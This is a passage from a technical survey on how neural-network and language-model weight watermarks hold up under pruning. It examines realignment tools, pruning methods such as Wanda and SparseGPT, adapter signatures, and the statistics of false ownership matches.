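This is close to the experiment needed to test channel pruning, but Li and colleagues do not report whether they deleted the pruned neurons or only zeroed them, what share they pruned, or how accurate the networks remained. The percentages count successful verifications rather than correct bits. According to de Sousa Trias and colleagues, a verification succeeded when the BER was below 40%, so the 74.3% could include many readings with many bit errors. It is also unclear whether the failures came from misidentified neurons or from damage to the signature itself.

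*Linear Functionality Equivalence Attack against Deep Neural Network Watermarks* (Li, Wang and Liew, 2023) describes NeuronMap, a method that can realign a marked layer even when neurons are missing. The owner stores the layer's original responses to a set of inputs. NeuronMap collects the suspect network's responses to the same inputs and pairs each neuron with the original whose responses are most nearly proportional to its own. If structural pruning has removed neurons, NeuronMap first adds rows of zeros to restore the original number of rows. The surviving neurons return to their original positions and the zeros fill the gaps, so the owner can read the signature as if they had known which channels were removed.

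The published algorithm needs a small change to do this. It assigns each row of zeros a scale of zero, which produces a matrix with no inverse, and the next step requires the inverse. Setting the scale to 1 for missing neurons would fix this. For a signature in averaged weights, the owner would also have to apply the mapping to the layer before the marked one, because that layer's outputs determine the order of the key's columns.

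Li and colleagues evaluated NeuronMap on six networks, with 20 marked copies and 20 independent models of each. They measured how well verification separated the two groups on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they reordered and rescaled both marked layers, the linear key scored between 0.48 and 0.54. NeuronMap restored the score to 1.00 on all six networks. The neuron pruning they used for comparison set randomly chosen parameters to zero, so it did not test the provision for deleted neurons.

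### Added channels and deleted channels

Structural obfuscation changes tensor shapes by adding channels. Yan and colleagues insert dummy neurons that leave the network's outputs unchanged. The simplest have only zero weights. Others are added in groups whose outputs cancel, or are made by splitting one neuron into several that together produce the same effect. The attack then reorders and rescales the neurons to hide the additions.

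A linear key is too short if the layer gains an input channel and too long if it loses one. To make extraction possible, Yan and colleagues had the extractor discard the neurons with the smallest average weights until the layer had its original size. Even so, adding fewer than 5% dummy neurons pushed the rescaled BER of Uchida and colleagues' signature above 50%, the level at which Yan and colleagues count a signature as removed, while accuracy stayed at 91.55%. The BER for DeepSigns reached 47.59%. Restoring the original number of channels is therefore not enough if they are the wrong channels or in the wrong order.

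Yan and colleagues then gave the owner full knowledge of the attack method and an algorithm to merge or delete the dummy neurons. No dummies remained, but the rescaled BER was still 52.99% for Uchida and colleagues' scheme and 52.74% for DeepSigns. The owner did not know how the attacker had rescaled the neurons, and could recover the signature only by comparing the suspect network with the original marked model.

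Jiang and colleagues built CANON to undo this attack. It runs a set of inputs through the suspect network and groups channels that are active on the same inputs and have proportional average responses. If a group's combined effect on every later layer is close to zero, CANON deletes the group. Otherwise, it merges the group into one channel. It then rewrites all the layers that use those channels, including layers joined by residual connections.

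CANON's perfect recovery also depends on the original model. Without it, CANON can still find and remove the dummy channels, so Jiang and colleagues present the model as optional, but the recovered channels may be in the wrong order or at the wrong scale. The figures below show the difference this makes. For these tests, Jiang and colleagues enlarged each layer of a ResNet-18 by at least 20%. The ranges cover five versions of the attack.

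| Share of bits read correctly | Uchida and colleagues | RIGA |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 100% | 97.66% |
| After the attack | 45–61% | 45.31% |
| After CANON, without matching to the original | 43–60% | 97.66–99.22% |
| After CANON, matched to the original | 100% | 97.66% |

When Jiang and colleagues left out the deliberate reordering and rescaling, they could read every bit with the linear key after CANON had removed zero or cancelling dummies, without matching to the original. This confirms that the order and scale of the channels, rather than damage to the weights, had prevented the reading. When the attack had split channels, they could still read only 57.81% of the bits.

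RIGA's results look better but are open to doubt, because its extractor read some rearranged layers more accurately than the original layer. The extractor may be insensitive to the order of the weights, or it may favour the owner's bits whatever the input, and it might do the same under heavy pruning.

CANON cannot restore channels that pruning has deleted. When an attacker adds channels, the suspect network still contains everything needed to rebuild the original ones, even if they are split, rescaled or out of order. When pruning cuts a layer from 64 channels to 48, the weights of the other 16 are gone. Infinitely many 64-channel layers would leave the same 48 channels after pruning, so the original layer cannot be determined from those that remain. CANON looks for redundant channels to remove, and pruning adds none. The check that Jiang and colleagues use to certify a recovery would also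 fail, because it requires every channel to have a counterpart in the original model.

The owner could copy the missing weights from the original model, but those weights would carry part of the signature. Filling 144 of the 576 positions in an unrelated network this way would lower the BER from 50% to an expected 39%, assuming that both networks have averages of similar size, and this drop would be false evidence of ownership. Filling the gaps with zeros is safer because zeros add nothing to any score. The owner can still legitimately use the original model to locate the gaps.

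### Signatures stored in pruning rates

Zhao and colleagues store the signature in the number of channels pruned from each layer, rather than in the weights. The owner divides the range of pruning rates from 0 to 70% into equal intervals, each standing for a different group of bits, and prunes the layer to the middle of the chosen interval. To read the signature, the owner compares each layer's width with its width in the original unmarked network. With three bits per layer, there are eight intervals, each 8.75 percentage points wide. The bits 010 correspond to a pruning rate of 21.875%, which removes 14 channels from a layer of 64.

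Zeroing weights cannot damage this signature, since it does not change the number of channels. The extractor only counts channels, so it does not need index alignment within a layer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the scheme perfectly resists parameter pruning and retraining. This follows from the design, so they did not need to measure it. But the protection lasts only as long as the zeros stay in place. If pruning zeroes a whole channel and an engineer then deletes it to save computation, the count changes.

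Pruning more channels attacks the signature directly. The owner prunes to the middle of an interval, so the safety margin is half the interval's width.

| Bits per layer | Capacity of ResNet-164 | Margin, share of original channels | Margin in a 64-channel layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 bits | 17.5% | About 11 channels |
| 2 | 324 bits | 8.75% | About 6 channels |
| 3 | 486 bits | 4.4% | About 3 channels |

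Suppose the owner encoded the bits 011 in a 64-channel layer by removing 20 channels. If a thief removes three more, the pruning rate rises from 31.25% to 35.9% and the extractor reads 100, so all three bits are wrong. A Gray code, which numbers the intervals so that neighbours differ in only one bit, would limit the damage to a single error. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that storing more bits in a layer makes the signature less robust to structural changes, but they did not test further channel pruning. Their accuracy figures suggest that the attack might do little lasting harm to accuracy. The marked networks had already lost about 35% of their channels and recovered most of their accuracy with retraining, and a thief with training data could repeat the process.

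With one bit per layer, the attack has to remove more. A layer that carries a 0 has already lost 17.5% of its channels, and the thief must remove about 21% of the rest to turn the 0 into a 1. Further pruning can only raise a layer's pruning rate, so it never turns a 1 into a 0. If the thief prunes every layer heavily enough, every bit is read as 1 or falls outside the permitted range, and a random signature has a bit error rate (BER) of about 50%.

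An extractor with an adjustable boundary could survive a uniform cut. If the thief removes 25% of the remaining channels from every layer, the two original pruning rates of 17.5% and 52.5% become 38.1% and 64.4%. Both now exceed the fixed boundary of 35% and are read as 1, but they still form two separate groups, so the owner could place a new boundary between them. This would fail if the thief cut each layer by a different amount, because the groups would no longer be clearly separated.

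The thief could also lower a layer's apparent pruning rate by adding dummy channels, without losing accuracy. CANON should be more useful here than it was for signatures in weights, because the owner needs only the correct number of channels. Merging or deleting the dummies could restore the signature even if the order and scale of the remaining channels were unknown.

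## Pruning of signatures in language models and adapters

Most of the networks pruned in the experiments above were image classifiers. Language models are far larger, their weights are laid out differently, and engineers usually prune them with methods that use more than weight magnitude.

### What pruning can remove from a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer has an embedding matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. It looks up the row for each token of a text and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, with query, key, value and output matrices, and a feed-forward part, with two or three more matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, about 455 times as many as the convolutional layer that Uchida and colleagues pruned.

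All the layers share one hidden width, because each reads a list of numbers of the same length and adds its result to that list. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) work out in *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* how an attacker could reorder the list without changing the model's answers. The attacker would have to rearrange the embedding matrix, the matrices of every layer and the final output matrix to match. Narrowing the hidden width also changes almost every matrix, because it removes rows or columns from them.

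Removing an attention head changes less of the model and keeps the hidden width the same. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) describes it as deleting several columns from the query, key and value matrices of one layer and several rows from that layer's output matrix. Engineers can also remove whole layers. In Qwen3-8B, one layer holds 2.7% of the parameters, according to *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026). *A Survey on Model Compression for Large Language Models* (2023) cites LLM-Pruner as a method that narrows a model and Shortened LLaMA as one that removes layers. Both then train a small adapter to recover the lost performance.

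### Wanda and SparseGPT

Wanda, which multiplies a weight's magnitude by the size of its input, gives the weight in row i and column j the score

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the length of the list of values that input j takes on some sample text. A weight of 0.30 whose input has length 2 scores 0.6, while a weight of 0.05 whose input has length 40 scores 2.0. Magnitude pruning would delete the second weight first, and Wanda would delete the first. Wanda compares weights only within a row and removes the same share from each row.

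SparseGPT also adjusts the weights that remain. It works through a matrix one block of columns at a time and tries to keep the pruned matrix's outputs on the sample text close to the original outputs. If X holds the inputs and H = XXᵀ, deleting weight w_q raises the squared output error by

w_q² / [H⁻¹]_qq

provided that the other weights in the row change by

−(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) · H⁻¹_:,q

where H⁻¹_:,q is column q of the inverse. The correction uses the fact that inputs are often related. Suppose two inputs are almost always equal and have weights of 0.3 and 0.5. Deleting the first weight and raising the second to 0.8 leaves the output nearly unchanged.

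The same correction can change a signature's score considerably. If a linear key multiplies these two weights by 1.2 and −0.7, they contribute 0.36 − 0.35 = 0.01 to the score. Deleting the first weight without the correction would make the contribution −0.35, but the correction makes it −0.56.

Both methods need little data and computing time. In *ROSE*, a paper on language-model pruning unrelated to the watermarking paper of the same name, Su and Wang used 128 text samples of 2,048 tokens each. Pruning LLaMA-2-7B took under two minutes with Wanda and under five with SparseGPT, without retraining. The next table gives their perplexities on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

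| Model and method | Unpruned | 60% sparsity | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, magnitude | 6.14 | 338,000 | 1,620,000 | 8,540,000 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, Wanda | 6.14 | 23.3 | 123.8 | 987 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, SparseGPT | 6.14 | 15.2 | 40.5 | 203 |
| Mistral-7B, magnitude | 5.32 | 31.4 | 8,880 | 13,400 |
| Mistral-7B, Wanda | 5.32 | 11.1 | 57.3 | 236 |
| Mistral-7B, SparseGPT | 5.32 | 9.4 | 21.5 | 78.7 |

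Magnitude pruning at 60% leaves this LLaMA-3 model with a higher perplexity than if it gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability, which would produce a perplexity of about 128,000. The newer methods do little harm at 50% sparsity. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced Wanda, reports a perplexity of 6.44 for LLaMA-2-7B after Wanda and 6.52 after SparseGPT, compared with 5.47 for the unpruned model in Su and Wang's tests. Wanda also fails at 80% sparsity, where *QK-Wanda* (2026) reports perplexities above 1,000 for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

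Larger models tolerate more pruning. Su and Wang found that at 70% sparsity, LLaMA-2-70B's average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 73.6% to 49.5% with magnitude pruning, 62.8% with Wanda and 65.4% with SparseGPT. LLaMA-2-7B's fell from 66.7% to 35.4%, 37.1% and 45.4%, respectively.

At equal sparsity, Wanda and SparseGPT probably weaken a signature in the weights more than magnitude pruning does, and they leave the thief with a better model. Deleting the smallest weights in a matrix removes the least squared norm for a given number of zeros. Wanda therefore removes at least as much, and the squared-norm estimate implies that it lowers each bit score by at least as much on average. SparseGPT also moves the matrix at least as far from the original, since no matrix with that many zeros is closer than the magnitude-pruned one.

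Pruning may affect signatures in activations differently. SparseGPT is designed to preserve each layer's outputs, so it should disturb average activations less than magnitude pruning does, at least when the owner's key inputs resemble the sample text SparseGPT uses. Su and Wang measured a relative output error of 0.22 for magnitude pruning, 0.14 for Wanda and 0.09 for SparseGPT in one attention matrix of LLaMA-2-7B at 70% sparsity.

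### SEAL: a secret matrix in an adapter

Many developers adapt a published language model by training a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead of the whole model. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and the adapted model uses W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension, the rank r, is small, often 32 or less. The developer can publish B and A without W.

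Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, sign such an adapter by placing a secret r × r matrix C between the two parts, so that the model trains with W + BCA. C itself never changes, and B and A learn to work with it. After training, the owner splits C into two factors, C = C₁C₂, and publishes B' = BC₁ and A' = C₂A, which look like an ordinary adapter. To read C back, the owner needs the unpublished B and A and computes

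C_ext = B⁺B'A'A⁺

where B⁺ and A⁺ are pseudo-inverses, matrices for which B⁺B and AA⁺ are the identity. If pruning removes D_B from B' and D_A from A', the result becomes

C_ext = (C₁ − B⁺D_B)(C₂ − D_A A⁺)

Each factor is a linear function of the published weights, computed with a pseudo-inverse instead of the random key. Each entry in a factor depends on hundreds or thousands of weights, so pruning the small ones changes the entry little.

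Oh and colleagues zeroed the smallest weights of the adapter and tested whether C_ext was still related to C. They counted the signature as detected if the probability of a match that close occurring by chance was below 0.0005. Detection succeeded until 99.9% of the adapter's weights were zero. Accuracy on commonsense reasoning tasks fell as sparsity rose and was severely reduced by that point. They report this decline only as curves. Before pruning, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 82.7% to 83.8% on these tasks with a signed adapter and 81.7% with an ordinary one.

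Pruning an adapter cannot ruin the underlying model, because at 100% sparsity the thief still has the original W, which is usually free to download. The relevant loss is therefore the adapter's improvement over W. A thief who removes nearly all of the adapter keeps almost nothing of what they stole.

The 99.9% figure also depends on a very sensitive test. In the retraining experiments, the secret matrices had 163,840 entries in total, which corresponds to 160 adapted matrices at rank 32. If these entries were random bits, matching 50.4% of them would be enough to pass at the same level. The test could therefore detect a signature at 99.9% sparsity even if almost all of its content were lost, whereas a BER of zero on a 256-bit signature means that every bit was recovered.

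The pruning result covers only extraction, one of SEAL's two ways of proving ownership. Oh and colleagues advise against relying on extraction in a dispute before a third party, because a thief could invent matrices that extract a different C. The owner instead shows that the adapter works equally well with C and with a second secret matrix used during training. But this procedure first checks that BCA equals the published product B'A', and any pruning that changes the product makes the check fail. The check would need to allow some tolerance, or the owner would need to produce the unpruned adapter and show separately that the suspect's copy came from it.

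They also reduced the adapter's rank in steps from 32 to 1, keeping the strongest directions of B'A'. This changes the shapes of B' and A' but not of their product, so the extractor can still be applied. For an adapter on Gemma-2B, they report that C remained detectable and accuracy did not change. The unchanged accuracy is surprising because they attribute SEAL's robustness partly to the adapter's strength being spread over many directions, and a rank-1 adapter keeps only one.

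The signature is probably more vulnerable to retraining than to pruning. After one more epoch of ordinary adapter training, the probability of a chance match was below 10⁻¹⁷⁷ in three of four tests, but it was 9 × 10⁻⁶ in the fourth, which continued training on the same instructions. Oh and colleagues did not combine retraining with pruning.

### A signature in the embedding matrix

Guo and colleagues write their signature into a trained model without further training. They choose 50 rows of the embedding matrix at random. In each row, they shuffle the entries with a secret permutation and recalculate between 5 and 20 of them so that multiplying the shuffled row by a matrix A gives a result near zero. A is computed from other embedding rows and the product of the first layer's query and key matrices, so a thief cannot alter A by rescaling one of those two matrices and undoing the change in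 the other.

The owner tests for the signature's presence instead of reading bits from it. The owner recomputes A from the suspect model, applies the secret permutation to each marked row and measures how far the result is from zero, then repeats this with many random permutations of the same row. In one suggested setting, a row counts as a match if the secret permutation ranks among the best 20%, and the signature counts as present if at least 30 of the 50 rows match. An unmarked model should average 10 matches. This comparison gives some protection against pruning, because anything that only shrinks a row affects the results for the secret and random permutations alike.

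Guo and colleagues tested pruning on Llama3-8B, Phi3-4B and Gemma-2B by setting 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the neurons to zero, chosen across the whole model. Detection was close to 100% in all three models at 10% pruning. It declined with heavier pruning, but they argue that this does not matter because the models' accuracy drops sharply beyond 30%. The paper presents both results as curves.

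Guo and colleagues measured accuracy on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions with four possible answers each. Before pruning, Llama3-8B scored 52.2% and Gemma-2B scored 32.0%. Guessing would score 25%, so Gemma-2B had little accuracy to lose, and a thief interested in English text or programming would care about other tasks. They did not retrain the pruned models. They also tested no pruning levels between 10% and 30%, the range that matters most because it contains the heaviest pruning a thief might accept.

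Trimming the vocabulary is a more direct threat. An engineer who needs only one language may delete the embedding rows of tokens that the application never uses. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this could remove a signature placed in rare tokens, so they choose rows at random. But this only makes the loss proportional to the share of the vocabulary deleted. Deleting half would leave about 25 of the 50 marked rows, too few to reach 30 matches. They argue that trimming would damage the model's handling of unfamiliar tokens, though a thief with a narrow application might accept that.

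### LineageMark: four signatures in one model

*LineageMark* is meant for models that several developers adapt in turn, each adding a signature. Its tests on white-box attacks used OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, after four users had each written 32 bits into it. A user's key assigns selected weights to bits and gives each weight a sign, φ = +1 or −1. In each matrix, the score for a bit is

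z = Σ φ_e W_e

where e runs over the weights assigned to that bit. Embedding shifts the weights until the score is at least 0.5 on the correct side of zero.

The paper describes the final reading as a vote between matrices, weighted by the size of each score. Positive scores count toward a 1 and negative scores toward a 0, and the bit is whichever value has the larger total. This is equivalent to adding up all the scores and taking the sign, so LineageMark's extractor is a fixed linear key with a threshold of zero, spread over many matrices, and the earlier calculations for linear keys apply to it.

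Each weight's score is its magnitude times a stability measure, and the owner may edit the top 75% in each row. The stability measure is the same for every weight in a row, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and the editable weights are the largest three quarters of each row by magnitude. Magnitude pruning that removes up to 25% of each row would remove none of them, while Wanda could remove some whose inputs are small.

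The pruning test set randomly chosen weights to zero and gave these results.

| Weights zeroed at random | First user | Second user | Third user | Fourth user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 84.4% | 100% | 100% | 96.9% |

The weakest result, 84.4%, is 27 correct bits out of 32. The paper's threshold for accepting a signature is 75%, or 24 bits, so all four signatures would still pass. The first signature had gone through three rounds of retraining before pruning, which may explain its errors, but the newest one also had one wrong bit.

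At 60% pruning, 6 of the 128 bits were wrong. In the calculation used for NeuralMark, this corresponds to a ρ (score relative to random fluctuations) of about 2. The same ρ predicts fewer than one wrong bit at 40%, which fits the results. At 80%, it predicts about 20, or an average of 5 per user, which would still pass. However, six errors are too few for a firm extrapolation, and the four signatures probably have different margins.

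Magnitude pruning at 60% should do less damage, since it removes only about 13% of the squared norm if the weights are normally distributed.

The paper does not report how well OPT-1.3B worked after pruning. Its only general accuracy figures are for the smaller OPT-125M, where adding four signatures and retraining three times lowered average accuracy on three tasks from 47.5% to 47.3%. Randomly deleting 60% of the weights without retraining would probably make OPT-1.3B useless, but the paper gives no evidence on whether the model was still useful after 20% or 40% were deleted.

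### Which kinds of pruning remain untested

A literature search up to December 2026 found no test of Wanda or SparseGPT against an embedded signature that is read from a language model's weights. It also found no test in which an attacker tried to remove such a signature by cutting attention heads, layers or part of the width of the matrices holding it.

The nearest experiment removed experts from a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. In *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) sign each customer's copy by adding chosen adapters to its attention weights. The adapters make secret trigger phrases activate particular experts. The owner can read the resulting code from the router's choices or by comparing the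 attention weights with those of the original model.

Their attacker suspects that the scheme uses rarely active experts, and so removes the least active ones. Removing 25% of the experts in the marked layers changed perplexity by at most 2.1%, but reduced the share of code positions that the owner could read from the router to between 69% and 77%. Removing 50% reduced it to between 33% and 59%. The share that the owner could read from the attention weights stayed at 100% throughout, on all five models. This result provides little evidence about structured pruning of a marked matrix, because the attack did not change the attention weights.

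| Source | Pruning tested | Signature afterwards | Model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Smallest adapter weights zeroed | Detected until 99.9% | Accuracy falls; curves only |
| Oh and colleagues | Adapter rank cut from 32 to 1 | Detected | Accuracy reported as unchanged |
| Guo and colleagues | 10–90% of neurons zeroed | Near 100% detection at 10% | Sharp drop beyond 30%; curves only |
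| *LineageMark* | 20–60% of weights zeroed at random | No errors at 40%; 84.4–100% of bits correct at 60% | Not reported |
| Liu and colleagues | 5–50% of experts removed | 100% when read from attention weights | Perplexity within 2.1% up to 25% |

Related work gives some reason for concern. Fingerprints identify a model by features it already has instead of an embedded signature, and *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that parameter-based fingerprints collapsed under aggressive structured pruning. According to *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026), researchers have not systematically studied how Wanda and SparseGPT work when adapted to whole heads, even without signatures.

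Wanda may harm some schemes less than others. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes EmMark, which places its bits in weights chosen for their magnitude and their sensitivity to activations. Wanda tends to keep similar weights. The survey calls EmMark robust to pruning. Guo and colleagues list it as not resistant, but they do not report a pruning test of it.

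The designs also suggest how structured pruning would affect each scheme. LineageMark's keyed choices depend on the layer, matrix, row and column numbers. Deleting one layer would renumber all the later ones, but the owner of a 24-layer model would have only 24 possible deletions to try. Narrowing the hidden width would be more serious because it would misalign the indices in every matrix, so the copies of the signature in other matrices would not help. The owner could find the missing entries by comparing the columns of the embedding matrix with those of the original model, but LineageMark would then lose the advantage of verification without the original. Even then, the deleted weights would no longer contribute to each score.

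When pruning removes rows from B', SEAL could extract C₁ more accurately if the owner removed the same rows from the secret B and computed a new pseudo-inverse. The remaining rows still satisfy B' = BC₁, so they determine C₁ exactly if they have rank r, and the same holds for the columns of A'. An adapter of rank 32 with 4,096 rows could lose most of them without any error in the extracted matrix, if the owner knew which rows were missing and the thief had not retrained the rest.

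## What a bit error rate at a given sparsity proves

The result of most of these tests is a bit error rate. A low rate after pruning is evidence of ownership only if an unrelated network is unlikely to produce one by chance.

### The chance of a false match

Suppose an unrelated network matches each bit with probability one half, independently of the other bits. The chance that it gets at most k of n bits wrong is

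P = (1/2ⁿ) Σ C(n, i), summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. For a perfect reading this is simply 1/2ⁿ, so an unrelated network matches a four-bit signature one time in 16. A 256-bit signature with 20% errors (51 wrong bits) is far stronger evidence, since P is then about 2 × 10⁻²³.

The next table shows how many wrong bits an owner can accept while keeping the chance of a false match below one in a billion.

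| Signature length | Chance of a perfect match | Wrong bits allowed | As a BER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1 in 16 | Too short to qualify | – |
| 32 bits | 1 in 4.3 billion | 0 | 0% |
| 64 bits | 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 8 | 12.5% |
| 128 bits | 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 30 | 23% |
| 256 bits | 1 in 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 80 | 31% |

A bit error rate of 20% would meet this standard with a 128-bit signature but not with a 64-bit one. These probabilities also apply only to a single comparison, so an owner who checks 1,000 unrelated models for a four-bit signature should expect about 62 perfect matches by chance.

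Short signatures also make a pruning test imprecise. If each bit has probability e of being wrong after pruning, all n bits are correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest e that is plausible after an error-free reading: 1.2% for 256 bits, 8.9% for 32 and 53% for four. Four correct bits therefore do not rule out that pruning erased the signature completely, since e would then be 50%.

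### When the coin-toss assumption fails

The formula is exact if the signature bits are independent, fair random bits that had no influence on what the extractor reads from the suspect network. Each signature bit then matches the extractor's output with probability 1/2, even if the extractor returns mostly ones.

A random key with normally distributed entries gives the same guarantee for any signature, including the string of ones that Uchida and colleagues used. This is because, for fixed weights, the bit scores are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

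Other keys lack this symmetry. MPAI (Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence), a standards body that evaluates ways of tracing neural networks, describes a version of the same scheme whose key may consist of zeros and ones. Each score is then the sum of about half the averages. If there are M averages with mean μ and root-mean-square size r, the scores have

mean / standard deviation = √M · μ/r

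With 576 averages and a mean of only a tenth of r, this ratio is 2.4, and about 99% of the scores are positive. An unmarked network would then match almost all the bits of an all-ones signature, but only about half the bits of a random signature.

Repeated bits can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. DeepSigns applies one random matrix to every class it marks. If an owner wrote the same 64 bits into four classes with almost identical average activations, all four copies of a bit would be right or wrong together. Only 64 of the 256 readings would be independent, and the chance of a false match at 20% errors would rise from 2 × 10⁻²³ to about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

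The signature influences what a trained extractor reads, because the owner trains the extractor to return it. In the MeMark experiments, a trained extractor matched an average of 71.5% of the bits on unrelated inputs, yet for a 256-bit signature the coin-toss formula would give a match that good a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹². The false-match rate of a trained extractor therefore has to be measured.

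The formula also fails if someone chooses the key after seeing the model. For any network and any 256-bit string, a random linear key will get about half the bits wrong. Reversing all the signs in a row of the key reverses the sign of that row's score, so a fraudster can correct each wrong bit separately and get a perfect match within seconds. Yao and colleagues' NeuralMark blocks this by computing the signature from a hash of the key, so that changing any row also changes the signature.

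Wang and Kerschbaum list a requirement meant to exclude keys that fit every network, which they call non-trivial ownership. For every key k, it demands

Pr[Extract(w, k) = m] ≈ 1/|𝕄|

where the probability is over random weights w and random messages m, and |𝕄| is the number of possible messages. As written, this excludes nothing. A random message equals any given string with exactly this probability, so an extractor that always returned the same string would pass. The requirement needs to fix the message and vary only the network. To prevent forged keys, Wang and Kerschbaum suggest that the owner publish a timestamped cryptographic commitment, which fixes the key without revealing it. For the coin-toss formula to apply, the commitment must cover the signature as well and predate the owner's access to the suspect model.

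### What counts as removal

Researchers have used very different decision thresholds. The last column of the table below gives the probability that an unrelated network would pass at the signature length shown, assuming each bit has a 50% chance of matching.

| Source | The signature counts as removed if | Length | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Any bit is wrong | 128 bits | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ |
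| Yao and colleagues | More than 29 bits are wrong | 256 bits | 1.5 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| Wang and Kerschbaum | More than 15% of bits are wrong | 256 bits | 4 × 10⁻³² |
| *LineageMark* | More than 25% of bits are wrong | 32 bits | 0.35% |
| Lukas and colleagues, linear key on CIFAR-10 | More than about 42% of bits are wrong | 100 bits | About 5% |

The thresholds in the first two rows are almost equally strict about false matches. But allowing 29 errors in a 256-bit signature gives an owner much more protection against pruning than allowing none in a 128-bit signature.

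A short signature is unreliable even when a perfect reading is required. Chen and colleagues also require a nonzero bit error rate on unmarked models, but some of their marked networks carried only four bits. One in 16 unmarked networks would match all four bits by chance, giving an error rate of zero.

Rouhani and colleagues, from the same research group, tolerated more errors in the DeepSigns watermark that the owner reads from the network's answers. They required the calculated chance of an unrelated network giving enough of the chosen answers by luck to be below one in 1,000. With 20 secret inputs and ten classes, their formula allows up to 12 wrong answers. They note that a threshold must allow for changes such as pruning, but they set no comparable threshold for the signature in the activations.

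Wang and Kerschbaum did not apply the 15% threshold from their retraining tests to magnitude pruning. They described their review classifier's bit error rate of about 20% as far below 50%. That rate would have counted as removal under the retraining threshold, but by the coin-toss formula the signature was still overwhelming evidence. They left open how similar the extracted and original signatures must be to prove ownership.

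### Thresholds calibrated on unmarked networks

Lukas and colleagues found that the schemes they surveyed came without a way to set a threshold, so they measured one for each. They generated 100 random 100-bit keys and applied them to 30 unmarked models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. They then fitted a normal distribution to the number of matching bits and set the threshold so that 5% of readings from unmarked models would exceed it.

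For the linear key, the measured thresholds were 57.98% of bits correct on CIFAR-10 and 58.17% on ImageNet. The coin-toss assumption predicts almost the same value. The share of matches among 100 fair bits has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5%, so the threshold should be

50% + 1.645 × 5% = 58.2%

This is good evidence that the assumption holds for an ordinary linear key. DeepSigns fits the assumption less well. Its threshold was 58.48% on ImageNet but only 52.54% on CIFAR-10, which is so low that the unmarked readings must have averaged less than half or varied less than coin tosses would.

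A 5% false-match rate suits a study of attacks because it sets a lenient threshold for detecting the signature, so an attack that pushes the BER past 42% has made the signature nearly indistinguishable from chance. The same rate is too high to support an accusation, since one innocent model in 20 would be wrongly flagged. Measurements on 20 or 30 models cannot confirm a false-match rate of one in a billion. They can check whether readings near the average behave like coin tosses, but the probabilities of extreme readings still have to be calculated from the formula.

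To compare schemes with different thresholds, Lukas and colleagues rescale the share of correct bits, x, so that the threshold θ becomes 0.5 and a perfect reading stays at 1:

S(x) = max(0, (0.5x + 0.5 − θ) / (1 − θ))

For the linear key on CIFAR-10, rescaling turns a reading with 80% of bits correct into 0.76 and a chance-level reading, with 50% correct, into 0.41. A rescaled BER can therefore differ by several percentage points from the actual share of wrong bits.

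Their definition of a successful attack also limits utility loss: the network's accuracy may drop by no more than five percentage points.

### MPAI's procedure and results

MPAI has published a standard procedure for testing robustness. The tester starts with M unmarked networks and D signatures, and writes each signature into a separate copy of each network. Together with the M originals, this gives M × (D + 1) networks. The tester applies the same modification to all of them, then uses a detector to check whether each network carries a signature and counts the false alarms and missed detections. The tester also uses a decoder to read the signatures and measures the symbol error rate, which is equivalent to BER when the symbols are bits. The tester repeats this for each modification and strength.

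The procedure applies the same pruning to unmarked networks, which provides a control that RIGA and DICTION lack. If a trained extractor tended to return the owner's signature from any heavily pruned network, it would produce false alarms on the unmarked ones.

The procedure combines the results less satisfactorily. It divides the number of false alarms by M × (D + 1), although only the M unmarked networks can produce one. With ten unmarked networks and nine signatures, a detector that wrongly flagged five of the ten would have a reported false-alarm rate of 5% instead of 50%. The procedure also averages the symbol error rate over both marked and unmarked networks. In the same example, that would add about five percentage points even if every marked network were read perfectly. A later step pairs the average with the number of marked networks, so MPAI may have meant to leave the unmarked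 ones out.

The prescribed range for magnitude pruning is 1% to 90% of all weights, regardless of layer, or up to 99.99% when the tester targets one layer. For random pruning, it is only 1% to 10%. Under a linear key, deleting 10% of the weights at random reduces each bit score by about 10% on average, so passing that test is weak evidence of robustness. None of the steps combines pruning with retraining.

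MPAI has also published results for a version of the linear key of Uchida and colleagues in two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet8. The BER was zero at every pruning level. Instead of accuracy, MPAI reports a "relative error" that reaches 763%. A relative fall in accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so this is probably the relative increase in the error rate. A classifier whose error rate rose from 10.4% to 90%, the rate for guessing among ten classes, would show an increase of about 763%. The accuracies below are estimates that assume this interpretation is correct and that both networks were guessing at 90% sparsity.

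| Smallest weights zeroed | BER | Relative error, VGG16 | Estimated accuracy | Relative error, ResNet8 | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.5% | 90% | 3.1% | 80% |
| 50% | 0 | 10.9% | 88% | 73% | 67% |
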